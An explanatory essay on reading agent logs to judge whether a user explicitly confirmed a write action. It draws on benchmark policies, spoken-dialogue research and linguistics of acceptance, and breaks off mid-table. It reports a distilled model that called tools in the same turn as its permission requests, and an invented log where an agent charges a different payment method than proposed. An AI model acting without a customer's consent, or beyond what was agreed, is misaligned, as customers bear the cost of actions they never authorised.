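# Recognizing explicit user confirmation in logged agent conversations

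## What a confirmation rule requires and what a log records

Operators connect customer-service agents built on language models to software tools, which the agents can use to look up an order, cancel a flight or charge a card. A tool call that changes something outside the conversation, such as a booking, an order or a payment, is a *write action*. Customers cannot always reverse a write action, so some operators forbid their agents to take one until the customer has explicitly agreed to it.

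Someone checking later whether the agent followed this rule usually works from the *log*, the time-ordered record of the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results in one conversation. The check is often easy, as when the user says "yes, please" straight after a clear question. But users also answer "sure, whatever", say "go ahead" before they have heard the price, or agree to one thing and get another. In those cases, the reader needs to know exactly what the rule requires and how much of that the log can show.

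### The rule in τ-bench and τ²-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) includes a confirmation rule in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. An agent works for one of two invented businesses, an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can reach the business's database only through tools. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's tools can write to it. The agent also receives a policy document that sets out what it may do and under what conditions. The simulated customer receives a text, hidden from the agent, with a name, a goal and some preferences. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation, and a program then compares the final database with the one outcome the researchers marked as correct. If the customer wanted information, the program also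 checks for it in the agent's replies. A skipped confirmation can go undetected because the order ends up the same with or without it.

The retail policy's rule applies to "consequential actions that update the database", with cancel, modify, return and exchange listed in brackets. Before any of these, the agent has to "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revises this policy for a successor benchmark. Its retail rule covers "any action that updates the database", and the agent "must list the action details" before it obtains the same explicit yes. Without the word "consequential", one can no longer argue that correcting a customer's default address is too small a change to need a yes.

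The airline rule also ends by requiring the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes, but its scope is less clear. It applies to "any actions that update the booking database", and lists in brackets booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin class and updating passenger information. (The first version had "upgrading" instead of "changing", so a move to a cheaper cabin now counts too.) Neither version of the list includes cancelling a reservation, although one of the agent's six write tools does this. The list makes more sense as a set of examples, since a cancellation plainly updates the booking database and the rule says "any", but a strict reader could conclude that the agent may cancel without asking. It is harder to tell whether the rule covers sending a customer a compensation certificate, which another of the six tools does, because that may not change a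 booking.

The policy for telecom, the domain that Barres and colleagues added, has separate procedures rather than a general confirmation rule. To sell a customer more data, the agent asks how much they want, then has to "Confirm the price", then applies the data to the line. The procedure for changing plans uses the same three words. The wording doesn't specify who confirms what to whom. Presumably the agent states the price and the customer agrees to it, but an agent that had only checked the price against the list of plans could claim to have complied. For a customer who is travelling, the agent should switch on data roaming "at no cost for the user", and the policy includes no step where the customer agrees.

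For overdue bills, the agent sends a payment request without a prior yes from the customer. The request is itself a write action because it changes the bill's status. The customer, who also has tools in this domain, then accepts the request by making the payment. The log records that acceptance as a tool call by the user, possibly with no words of agreement nearby. A checker who required a typed "yes" before every write action would therefore fault telecom agents for breaking a rule they were never given. UK Government BEIS describes the policy in a later banking domain as a collection of documents that the agent has to consult, so the rule is harder to find and there is no single file to check the log against.

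In the description of the retail exchange tool, which the agent reads along with the policy, Yao and colleagues tell the agent to explain the exchange and to "ask for explicit user confirmation (yes/no) to proceed". The policy uses "obtain" instead of "ask for". If a customer says yes before being asked, the agent has arguably obtained confirmation under the policy, but the tool description still requires it to ask. Together, the two texts require a *proposal*, a message in which the agent states what it is about to do and asks whether to do it, followed by a reply in which the user agrees.

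The "(yes)" in brackets is less clear, since it could mean the literal word or agreement in general. Linguists call what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, accepting, rejecting or acknowledging, its *dialogue act*. A speaker can accept a proposal without saying "yes", as in "Please do", and can say "yes" only to show that they are still listening. In the opening figure of Yao and colleagues' paper, an agent offers to cancel a ticket and book a new one. The customer answers "In that case just cancel it", and the agent cancels without waiting for a "yes". The figure is a much shortened illustration, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rule requires acceptance, of which the word "yes" is only the most obvious form.

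The word "confirm" is also an unreliable guide. A retail customer who wants to cancel an order has to confirm the order number and the reason, which are facts. An airline agent may offer compensation only after "confirming the facts", which is a check the agent does. Neither is consent to a write action, but a search of the logs for "confirm" would return both along with actual consent.

Commercial products also have such rules. Workato's *User confirmation*, part of the documentation for a business agent product, describes an agent that pauses before it acts, shows the user the action and the values it will use, and asks for explicit confirmation. The user can correct the values and approve or deny the action, so an approval applies to the specific values on the screen. When an agent works only through conversation, the reader of the log has to infer from the text which values the user approved.

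### What the log holds and what it lacks

When everyone behaves, a log is enough to settle the matter. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, print a retail log from τ²-bench in which a customer wants to change how she pays for a $321.18 speaker. The agent looks up the order and finds that she paid by Mastercard. It tells her that the $60 on her gift card will not cover the price, and offers to move the payment to the Visa card ending in 8902. It adds that the Mastercard refund will take five to seven business days, and asks for a "yes". She replies, "Yes, please switch it to my Visa". The tool call that follows carries the number of that order and the identifier of that Visa card, the same identifier that the agent had included in its proposal. So the reader can check the details, the question, the answer, the order in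 which they came, and the match between what the agent proposed and what it did. (In the same message she asks the agent to "confirm once it's done", which is yet another use of the word.)

The order of events in a log is usually beyond dispute. Both versions of the benchmark forbid the agent to send a message and call a tool in the same turn, so a question, a reply and a call should come one after another. But agents do break this rule. The agent in the speaker log announces the change in the same turn as it makes it, which is harmless because the user had already said yes. Kong and colleagues report a much worse case. They trained a small language model to imitate a teacher model that specialised in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and then tested it on τ²-bench. In 94.3% of the turns in which it seemed to request something from the user, it also called a tool, and the text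 of the request never reached the user. In 55.8% of its 800 conversations, it made at least one call that depended on information or permission it had requested in that same turn, compared with 0.5% for the same model without this training.

Training on an unrelated task had badly damaged that model, so its numbers are not evidence of how often ordinary agents do this. The case still matters for reading logs, because a question in the log counts as a question only if the agent sent it and then waited for a reply.

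The log can also contain information the customer has not seen. Yao and colleagues' simulated customer cannot see what passes between the agent and its tools, and customers of real services generally cannot either. If a lookup returns a price, the log records it immediately, but the customer learns of it only when the agent puts it in a message. Someone reading the whole log can easily forget this and credit the customer with knowledge that only the agent had. To judge what the customer agreed to, one has to reread the conversation without the tool results.

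Logs usually don't record a user's tone, attention or state of mind. Yao and colleagues print a hidden instruction that describes a simulated customer as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Someone reading only the resulting short replies could not tell sadness from impatience or boredom. Researchers can check the instruction given to a simulated customer, but a real customer has none. Logs also don't show how carefully someone read before answering. Yao and colleagues mention one simulated customer who approved the lamp that the agent recommended without checking its features, and another who authorised the exchange of one item without knowing that the agent could make only a single exchange. In a log, such approvals may look the same as well-informed ones.

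The simulated customer in benchmark logs also sometimes makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators review such conversations and reported simulator error rates of 40% for retail and 47% for airline tasks. Most of these errors did not stop the agent from completing the task, but the simulator may still have said yes when its instructions did not call for it.

The benchmark's rule requires explicit confirmation, which a customer gives in words, so it is fair to judge the agent by the text. A rule that required real, attentive willingness would be impossible to check from a log. The agent couldn't follow it either, because in a text chat it sees only the same typed words that the log records. Voice services are an exception, since an agent that processes the sound of a caller's voice may have had evidence that a transcript leaves out.

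### The keyboard log

The speaker conversation clearly passes. An invented conversation, based on a real part of the retail policy, will illustrate cases that do not clearly pass. Under that policy, an agent may change the items in a pending order only once, and afterward can neither modify nor cancel the order. The customer must provide a payment method for any difference in price, which can be a gift card if its balance covers the difference. The agent should also remind the customer to check that they have named every item they want to change.

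The log has five entries. (1) The user writes, "Swap the keyboard in my order for the quiet one. Yes, go ahead." (2) The agent looks up the order and the product. (3) The agent writes, "It costs $20 more, charged to your card, and the order cannot be changed again. Shall I proceed?" (4) The user replies, "Sure, whatever." (5) The agent calls the modification tool with the user's gift card as the payment method.

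Entry 5 records the details of the change. The modification tool, like the exchange tool that Yao and colleagues print, takes an order number, the old and new items and a payment method. Payment method identifiers in the retail database begin with "gift_card" or "credit_card", so a reader can see which type the agent charged. The agent never gave the reminder about naming every item, which is a separate lapse regardless of how one interprets the user's replies.

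Two careful people could read the five entries and disagree about whether the user confirmed this write action, and for different reasons. One may doubt that entry 4 accepts anything, because people often say "sure" to agree but also to show that they have heard. Another may grant that it accepts but doubt that an acceptance with "whatever" attached satisfies a rule that requires an explicit yes. They may also doubt that the user knew the terms when agreeing, because the clearest consent in the log, "Yes, go ahead", comes in entry 1, before the agent had mentioned the $20 or that the order would be final, and the reply after those details is vague. Someone satisfied on all of these points could still ask whether the yes covers this call, because the agent proposed a charge to "your card" in entry 3 and charged a gift card in entry 5.

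## Explicit and implicit confirmation in spoken dialogue systems

The distinction between explicit and implicit confirmation comes from telephone information services, which made so many speech recognition errors that they had to keep checking what callers had said. Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* describes an Italian railway service that recognised only 52% of words correctly in its first trial, in March 1993. A caller might ask for a train from Torino and the system would register Trento.

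*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) illustrates both kinds of confirmation with a caller who wants to go to Swalmen. In explicit confirmation, the system asks, "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" In implicit confirmation, it asks, "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", which repeats what the system understood while moving on to the next item. If the caller doesn't object, the system takes Swalmen to be correct.

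Research on spoken dialogue systems uses "explicit" and "implicit" to describe the system's question, while an agent's policy uses "explicit" to describe the user's answer. Researchers also differ on what counts as explicit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Grounding Strategies for Conversational Agents* (Zou, 2020) uses "explicit feedback" for a system that responds "OK, Wednesday" and then asks for the time of the meeting. That system never asks whether Wednesday is right, so the user has not given the explicit confirmation that a confirmation rule requires.

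### What the system infers from each reply

*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) describes the simple rules that RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University, used to interpret replies. The system kept a confidence score for each item it had recognised. After an explicit question such as "Did you say 10 a.m.?", a "yes" or "right" raised the score to 0.95, and a "no" or "wrong" deleted the item.

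The system needed more rules for implicit questions. Suppose it said "starting at 2 p.m." and asked until what time the caller needed the room. If the caller gave a different starting time, the new time replaced the old one. If the caller said "no", the system discredited the 2 p.m. start, unless it had also asked a yes/no question that the "no" could be answering. Any other reply raised the score to 0.95, even one that gave an end time and ignored the start. Ignoring the repeated item therefore had the same effect as saying "yes" to an explicit question.

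One of Danieli and Gerbino's example calls shows why a designer might accept this inference. A caller asks to travel from Milano to Roma, but the system registers Merano instead of Milano and asks, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller answers, "No, I want to leave from Milano in the evening." The system changes the departure city and treats Roma as confirmed. This is reasonable, since a caller who corrected one city would probably have corrected the other if it had been wrong.

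The inference is weaker when the caller simply answers the next question. Zou summarises Clark and Schaefer's ranking of the ways people in conversation show that they have understood each other. From weakest to strongest, these are continued attention, a relevant next contribution, an acknowledgement such as "mm-hmm", a demonstration of what one has understood, and word-for-word repetition. Answering the next question is a relevant next contribution, the second weakest sign. Even word-for-word repetition shows only understanding, since people can repeat an offer without agreeing to it.

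### What confirmation costs and gains

The Italian service had two versions of the program that managed the conversation. One asked explicit questions that required a "yes" or "no" answer, while the other relied largely on implicit confirmation. In the first trial, 20 people who had never used a computerised telephone service called both versions. In the second, 15 of the laboratory's staff did the same. Success in the table means the caller got the information they needed.

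| Callers and version | Success | Average turns | Average time | Turns spent on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New callers, explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 10.0% |
| New callers, implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 27.0% |
| Staff, explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s | 9.5% |
| Staff, implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 15.0% |

The explicit version took longer but succeeded more often. The two versions also differed in other ways, though. The explicit version answered questions about services such as fares, which lengthened its calls, and it relied more on context to interpret what callers said. It also kept going when recognition failed, whereas the implicit version eventually referred callers to a human operator. So one can't tell how much of the gap in success came from the confirmation questions.

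The gap shrank from 27 percentage points to 13 in the second trial, when the system recognised 60% of words. The two groups of callers differed too, but it makes sense that implicit confirmation works better when there are fewer errors to catch.

If so, the best policy might be to confirm only when an error is likely. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a system could learn when to confirm. Their system, NJFun, was an experimental telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day. After recognising each one, it could ask an explicit question, such as "Did you say you want to go in the morning?", or continue without confirming. It never used implicit confirmation. It also had to choose between open questions and more restrictive ones.

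Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries different actions and uses a reward to work out which are best. For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls in which NJFun chose at random. A call earned a reward of 1 if the system ended by searching its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. From these calls the researchers estimated how good each action *a* was in each state *s* of the conversation:

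Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′. The maximum is the value of the best action available in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Each state included the speech recogniser's confidence and whether earlier items had caused trouble. The learned policy took the action with the highest Q in each state.

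The trained policy mostly confirmed items when the recogniser's confidence was low, with a different cut-off for each item. When 21 other employees made 124 calls to the trained system, it completed 64% of the tasks, up from 52% in training. The p-value was 0.059, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and callers' ratings did not change significantly. The policy also changed how NJFun asked its questions, so better confirmation may explain only part of the gain.

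### How callers respond to errors

Both strategies rely on callers to object when something is wrong. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) examines how callers do this. Twenty people made 120 calls to two Dutch train-timetable systems. One system asked only explicit confirmation questions, and the other asked mainly implicit ones. The main analysis covered 443 of these questions and the replies to them.

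Callers said "yes" or an equivalent in 93% of replies to correct explicit questions, but said "no" or an equivalent in only 57% of replies to incorrect ones. Many of the other callers just gave the right information. Another 6% of replies to incorrect questions contained a "yes", probably because the caller was accepting the correct part, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". After an incorrect implicit question, only 15% of replies contained a "no". These replies were about seven words long, compared with three when the question was correct, because callers had to correct the error and often answered the new question too.

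A better sign of trouble was whether the caller corrected anything. After implicit questions, callers corrected 92% of the errors and never "corrected" an item that was already right. When they corrected nothing, the item was right 98% of the time. These figures leave out 44 replies that the researchers had set aside before the analysis, including those in which a caller accepted a wrong result by accident or on purpose. In those cases a missing correction is misleading, so the figures support implicit confirmation less strongly than they appear to. Only 29 of the implicit questions in the analysis contained an error, so even a few more uncorrected errors would have lowered the 98% noticeably.

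Bohus counted such cases in 449 RoomLine sessions and got a very different result. Callers left 118 of 229 wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected, compared with 29 of 279 wrong explicit ones. They objected to only 2 of 554 correct implicit confirmations. From these counts, implicitly confirmed items that callers did not correct were right in 552 of 670 cases, or 82%. But 71% of all implicitly confirmed items were right, so the lack of a correction raised the chance that an item was right by only 11 percentage points. RoomLine usually chose between the two kinds of question by confidence score, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference in correction rates is large.

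Callers often had a sensible reason for not objecting. In 49 of the 118 cases, they corrected the error later in the call, and 47 of those errors would have stopped them from completing their task. Most of the errors they never corrected made no difference to the task, and only 14 did. For instance, a caller had no need to object if the system wrongly registered that they wanted a whiteboard but still offered a suitable room at the right time.

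RoomLine also repeated items incidentally, as when it said "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m." and then asked what size of room the caller wanted. Callers did not correct 319 of the 457 errors (70%) in items repeated this way. Chat agents often mention details similarly, in the middle of a message that ends with a question about something else.

### Confirming understanding and giving permission

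In all these experiments, the system was checking whether it had correctly recognised something the caller already knew. A caller who wants to leave from Milano can notice the mistake when the system says "Merano". A confirmation rule for agents also covers information that the user gets from the agent. In the keyboard log, the customer learns from the agent that the swap costs $20 and that the order will then be final. They have no price of their own to compare with the agent's, so they can't correct it and can only agree to it or refuse.

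Permission, unlike understanding, is also a decision. A customer can confirm that the agent has the right keyboard in mind and still be unsure whether it is worth another $20. Suppose the agent had written, "I'll charge the $20 to your card. Would you like the receipt by email?" and the customer had replied, "Yes, email is fine." RoomLine's rule for implicit confirmation would count the charge as confirmed because the customer did not object to it. The retail policy would not, because the agent asked only about the receipt.

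So a missing correction is weak evidence that the agent understood the user, and weaker evidence that the user gave permission. RoomLine's callers ignored errors that didn't stop them from getting a room. The keyboard customer will get the quiet keyboard whether the agent charges a credit card or a gift card, so they may not correct a wrong payment method, even though it affects their money.

NJFun's policy is a poor guide to when an agent needs permission, for a similar reason. It skipped confirmation when the recogniser's confidence was high, which makes sense if the only risk is a misheard word. But an agent reading typed messages can identify exactly what a customer asked for and still not have permission to charge them for it. NJFun's reward also depended only on whether the system searched for the right things. To learn when to ask permission, the system would have needed a penalty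 for acting without permission.

The wording of a question doesn't always show which kind of confirmation it seeks. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, studies TOOT, a train-information system that asked callers, "Do you want me to find the trains from Baltimore to Chicago" at a certain time. Although this is worded like a request for permission, it mainly checked the details, because TOOT was only going to search a timetable. If an agent asked a similarly worded question before charging a card, the answer would matter as permission. Siemens' *Confirming requests*, a design guide for industrial chatbots, bases its advice on the consequences of an action. Because a chatbot may reset a password without informing users or set up permissions incorrectly, the guide tells designers to always confirm such requests, but to ask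 only once.

Moving on may sometimes express agreement. Opfermann and Pitsch (2017) studied users who received an appointment suggestion and then three repeated requests to confirm it. All of them confirmed at the first repeated request. After the second and third, they tended either to show that something was wrong or to begin the next step themselves. Opfermann and Pitsch propose that a system could treat beginning the next step as implicit confirmation. But these users had already said yes to the appointment, so a customer who moves on without ever having agreed gives much weaker evidence.

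If a voice agent's log holds only the recognised text, a user's refusal may be missing from it. RoomLine's callers said "no" or an equivalent in 72% of their replies to explicit confirmation questions that were wrong, but it appeared in only 61% of the recogniser's output. A reader would need the recording to be sure whether the user refused.

### When implicit confirmation is enough

Implicit confirmation works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. It roughly halved the number of turns in the Italian trials, and a caller who heard "Merano" could correct it in one sentence before the system had done anything irreversible. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of spoken dialogue applications, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction and frustrate users. Mycroft AI's *Confirmations*, written for developers of a voice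 assistant, considers implicit confirmation suitable for most situations. In its example, the assistant repeats a request for a timer and needs no reply. If it has misheard the number of minutes, the user can set another timer.

The retail policy requires confirmation only for actions that update the database, so an agent can still use implicit confirmation for everything else. It can check which order and which keyboard the customer means while it looks them up, then ask one explicit question before it changes anything. Similarly, one of Krahmer and colleagues' Dutch systems confirmed items implicitly as it collected them, then asked one explicit question about all of them just before it searched the timetable. An agent's final question also has to cover the price and any other terms, because the customer needs to agree to those as well as the items they supplied. In a log, the earlier questions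 show what the agent had understood, but the permission has to come from the customer's reply to the final question.

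## Which replies accept a proposal and which only acknowledge it

A confirmation rule requires *acceptance*, a reply that agrees to the proposal. An *acknowledgement* shows only that the customer heard or understood the message, so it does not give permission. People use the same few words for both. Even straight after the agent's final question, "ok" may mean "do it" or only "I've read that", so the reader of a log has to work out from the surrounding conversation which one the customer meant.

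### Understanding and agreeing

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, explain why these words are so common in conversation. Speakers can't assume that others have understood a remark just because they made it. So one person presents a remark and the other gives some evidence of having understood it, until both believe the understanding is good enough for their purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this second step the "acceptance phase", but they mean accepting the remark as understood. Someone who answers "Would you like some coffee?" with "No, thanks" has accepted the question in this sense while refusing the coffee. A confirmation rule is about agreement, which Traum distinguishes from understanding in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, noting that some acceptances involve both.

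Even "yes" often expresses only understanding. In one of the British conversations that Clark and Schaefer analyse, someone reads out a bank's address over the telephone in six pieces. The listener says "yes" or "yeah" five times, each time meaning only "got that, go on". Clark and Schaefer, following the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, call such words *continuers*. They cite a count of long turns in the same collection, in which listeners made such a sound after a median of nine words.

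Typed chat removes some of this ambiguity, since a customer can't murmur "mhm" halfway through the agent's message. But an agent can still split a proposal across several messages. In Traum's example, one person tells another to move a boxcar to Corning, hears "ok", adds an instruction to load it with oranges, and hears "ok" again. Nobody could have known at the first "ok" that the instruction was unfinished. If the keyboard agent had sent the price, received an "ok", and then added that the order would be final, that "ok" might have been a continuer too.

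The meaning of a short reply such as "okay" or "yes" usually depends on what the first speaker said. Many turns come in pairs, such as a question and its answer, where the first turn makes a particular kind of reply relevant. In Clark and Schaefer's examples, "okay" accepts an invitation to dinner on Sunday, "yes?" after someone calls your name only shows that you are listening, and "yes, it was" after a complaint about a film agrees with an opinion.

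"Ok" after "Shall I proceed?" accepts the keyboard swap. If the agent's message had ended at "the order cannot be changed again", the same "ok" would most naturally have shown that the customer understood. "Uh-huh" works similarly, but it is weaker evidence of acceptance even after a question, because people so often use it to signal that the other person should keep talking. "Right" is weaker still, because people usually say it to agree that something is true and rarely to authorize an action.

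### How people infer acceptance when nobody has asked

Often one person says what they plan to do, the other says "okay", and both treat the matter as settled, even though the first never asked for agreement. Walker (1996) examines how this works in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, mostly using recordings of a radio programme on which callers asked for financial advice. She looked at 43 acceptances and 31 rejections, and left out explicit statements such as "Yes, I agree" because she considered their meaning straightforward.

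The replies Walker studied add no new information. Some are prompts, such as "uh huh", "I see", "sure", "right" and "okay". Others repeat the advice, paraphrase it or state something that follows from it. When the host tells a caller to put some money into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, the caller repeats, "Put that in a 2 and a half year." Walker argues that all these replies assert only that the listener has understood. They *implicate* acceptance, meaning they suggest it without stating it, so later evidence can cancel the suggestion.

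If a listener understood a proposal and had the chance to object but didn't, the speaker can infer by default that they accept it. This inference relies on two assumptions. The first is that both people recognise the moment just after a proposal, which Walker calls the *attitude locus*, as the listener's first chance to react to it. The second, her *Collaborative Principle*, is that people working on a problem together must reveal a disagreement as soon as they notice it.

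Walker also works out how strong this inference is. Anyone who makes a proposal assumes that the listener paid attention, heard it correctly, understood its meaning, drew the intended inferences and accepted it. Each assumption has one of three levels of support, which she ranks as

hypothesis < default < linguistic

An assumption has linguistic support when the listener has given explicit evidence for it in words. All five assumptions start as hypotheses because the listener hasn't replied yet. Any reply that raises no objection lifts them at least to the default level, and some replies lift particular assumptions further.

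| Reply to the proposal | Assumptions with linguistic support | Level of "accepted" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ("uh huh") | Attention | Default |
| Repetition | Attention, hearing | Default |
| Paraphrase | Attention, hearing, meaning | Default |
| Spelling out a consequence | Attention, hearing, meaning, inferences | Default |

Walker then applies a weakest-link rule, by which a conclusion is only as well supported as the weakest assumption behind it:

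support(conclusion) = min(support(a₁), …, support(aₙ))

So none of these replies can make us more confident than we are by default that the listener has accepted. Suppose the keyboard customer had written, "$20 more and no changes after that." That would be excellent evidence that they had read the terms, but it would give the agent no more permission than "uh huh" would.

Even a mild remark can defeat a default inference. On the programme, a caller turned down advice to cash in some insurance policies without saying "no". She said, "I wasn't considering cashing the policies, I was considering borrowing the money." The host had to assume that her earlier plan still stood. Walker formalises this assumption as another default rule, which overrides the inferred acceptance because acceptance is only a hypothesis until the listener replies. Other callers turned down advice by pointing out a bad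 consequence, denying something the advice depended on, or doubting that it was wise.

A reply can also repeat most of a proposal while rejecting a key part of it. Under Walker's rule, a reply rejects a proposal if it omits or replaces the element the speaker emphasised. In her example, one person suggests buying bananas and the other answers, "Let's buy some oranges." Similarly, a keyboard customer who wrote "Swap it and use my gift card" would accept the new keyboard but reject the charge to the credit card.

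Tone of voice can also defeat the inference that a listener has accepted what was said. In 24 of Walker's cases, a listener repeated, paraphrased or drew a conclusion from what the other person had just said, but ended with a high rise in pitch, which turned the reply into a query. In chat, only a question mark can signal this, and people often leave it out.

Walker classified all these replies herself, from a small collection, and recommends checking the categories on a larger one. Her main distinction doesn't depend on the counts, and it explains why operators ask for explicit confirmation. If the agent had written "I'll swap it for $20 more", received an "okay" and made the change, it might well have been right about what the customer wanted, but it would have relied on the inference that the rule forbids. The Collaborative Principle is also unreliable in customer service. RoomLine's callers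 often let errors pass, so an agent can't count on customers to object in time.

### What an "okay" responds to

Novick and Sutton, in *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems*, studied telephone calls in which 21 people tested a navigation service by asking for driving directions. A person, known as the wizard, played the part of the system. The calls contained 1,107 acknowledgements in 2,499 turns. Novick and Sutton sorted these by position, which affects what an "okay" in a log can mean.

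An "okay" can respond to what the other person has just said, but it doesn't guarantee that the speaker understood it, let alone accepted it. One caller, told to go north on Speer Boulevard, replied, "Okay. I want to go right on Speer?" The wizard had to explain that it was a left. Someone who stopped reading at "okay" would have thought the caller understood the directions. Similarly, a customer who is offered a keyboard and writes "ok, is that the wireless one?" hasn't yet accepted it.

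People also say "okay" to acknowledge answers to their own questions. Suppose the keyboard customer responds to "Shall I proceed?" by asking how long delivery will take. The agent answers "two days", and the customer writes "ok". The customer may be accepting the swap or only acknowledging the delivery time. Clark and Schaefer call this kind of detour a *side sequence*, and the original question still needs an answer once it ends. They also cite a finding that people acknowledged the answers to their own questions 41% of the time, and 50% of the time on the telephone. The agent should therefore repeat its question. If it didn't, a reader shouldn't take this "ok" as permission.

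People also say "okay" in the middle of their own turns. While giving a long set of directions, the wizard said "Okay, then you'll turn left" without waiting for a response. Novick and Sutton suggest that he was pausing to collect his thoughts. A customer who types "okay so it's $20 more and then I'm stuck with it" may be doing the same.

### Separate labels for separate jobs

DAMSL, a conversation annotation scheme that James Allen and Mark Core drafted in 1997, has annotators mark agreement and understanding separately. The labels for agreement include accept, accept part, maybe, reject part, reject, and hold, which is for replies that put off the decision. Those for understanding include acknowledging, repeating or rephrasing, and completing the other person's sentence. Under this scheme, "ok" after "Shall I proceed?" is an accept, "ok" after a bare statement of the price is an acknowledgement,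 and "How long will it take?" is a hold.

The current edition of the international standard, ISO 24617-2 (ISO, 2020), makes finer divisions. *Data categories for dialogue acts* (Bunt, 2015) covers its nine dimensions, or kinds of activity that an utterance can contribute to. Accepting an offer belongs to the task dimension, while showing that one has understood belongs to a dimension for feedback about one's own processing, where it is labeled "autoPositive".

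One reply can carry labels in both dimensions. In an example from *Annotated Examples*, a traveller asks when the next train to Utrecht leaves and is told, "The next train to Utrecht leaves I think at 8:32." The opening words repeat the question, so they count as positive feedback. The whole sentence is also an answer, which the annotator marks as uncertain. The standard lets annotators mark replies as conditional in a similar way. The DialogBank annotation guidelines (2015) also cover *functional dependences*, which link a response to the dialogue act it responds to. An annotator who labels an "ok" as accepting an offer therefore has to identify the offer.

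With separate labels for acknowledgment and acceptance, annotators have to judge understanding and agreement separately. An annotator who asks only "did the user respond positively?" would probably give "thanks" and "yes, do it" the same answer. Separate labels don't settle hard cases, since two people who disagree about an "ok" will choose different labels.

### Answers without a "yes"

Customers can also accept without these words. *A Hybrid Reasoning Model for Indirect Answers* describes an indirect answer as one that implies whether the thing asked about is true, and cites a study of spoken English in which 13% of responses to yes/no questions were indirect. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, suspected that the true share was higher. They searched film dialogue and found "yes", "no", "maybe" or a related word such as "okay" in only 53% of 6,327 replies to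 yes/no questions. Film dialogue is a poor guide to how customers type, but the result suggests that a short list of words misses many answers.

Louis and colleagues then built Circa, a collection of 34,268 pairs of questions and indirect answers. One group of crowd workers wrote yes/no questions for ten everyday situations, such as meeting a new neighbour. A second group answered them without using "yes", "no" or similar words. Five people from a third group judged how the person asking would interpret each answer, and the majority view became its label.

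Louis and colleagues trained several versions of BERT, a language model small by today's standards, to see whether a program could assign the same labels. The table gives the best version's F-scores when it had to choose among six labels. An F-score combines the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct with the share of true cases it found, and 100 is perfect.

| Meaning of the answer | Share of Circa | Model's F-score |
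|---|---|---|
| Yes | 42.3% | 89.8 |
| Probably or sometimes yes | 3.6% | 51.8 |
| Yes, on some condition | 7.5% | 89.8 |
| No | 31.6% | 86.6 |
| Probably no | 3.4% | 18.0 |
| In the middle | 1.9% | 41.3 |

The remaining answers had no majority label or fit none of these meanings. Overall, the model was right 84.8% of the time, or 88.2% when Louis and colleagues merged "probably yes" with "yes" and "probably no" with "no". In situations missing from its training data, it averaged 82.8% with six labels and 87.1% with four.

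The low score for "probably no" is less of a problem when checking for permission, because the model labelled 69% of those answers "no", and neither meaning allows the agent to act. Mistaking "probably yes" for "yes" would be worse, and the merged labels combine those two by design.

A model that saw only the answers reached 81.7% with the four merged labels, so the wording of a reply carries a lot of information. But the question can reverse a reply's meaning. When the question was "Do you need a nap?" and the answer was "I have plenty of energy", the answer-only model predicted "yes". Searching a log for positive-sounding replies without looking at what the agent asked will lead to the same kind of mistake.

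Later researchers drew the categories differently. The guidelines in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) label a conditional yes as "Yes", whereas Circa gives it a separate label. They label a reply such as "Well what's the situation?" as "Middle (Unknown)". Anyone using a classifier trained on such labels to check confirmations should first find out what its "Yes" includes, since a conditional yes may not authorise the agent to act.

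*Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in Dialogues from Multiple Domains* (2024) added three benchmarks from different domains, with 300 answers each, and reported that indirect answers were difficult even for large language models. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result and BERT's 88% probably both understate current models' abilities. Circa also represents customer-service logs imperfectly, because its questions come from friendly small talk, which rarely involves authorizing a card charge.

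An indirect answer that means "yes" may or may not be explicit. The most common such answers in Circa include "I would love to", "Let's do it" and "That would be good". Louis and colleagues count these as indirect because they lack the word "yes", but they openly express agreement. "That works for me" is the same kind of reply, so it satisfies a rule that requires acceptance in words.

If an agent proposes swapping a keyboard and the customer replies "I need it by Friday", the customer has stated a deadline but has not accepted the proposal. They may want the swap done quickly, want it only if the new keyboard arrives by Friday, or prefer to keep the old one if the swap would cause a delay. Even if most readers would guess that the customer meant "yes", the customer hasn't said so, and the agent could have found out by asking one more question.

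### Replies to the keyboard proposal

In entry 3 of the keyboard log, the agent states its terms and asks, "Shall I proceed?" The customer replies, "Sure, whatever", and the indifference of that reply is a separate problem. The table covers other replies the customer might have sent.

| Reply | What it accepts | Why |
|---|---|---|
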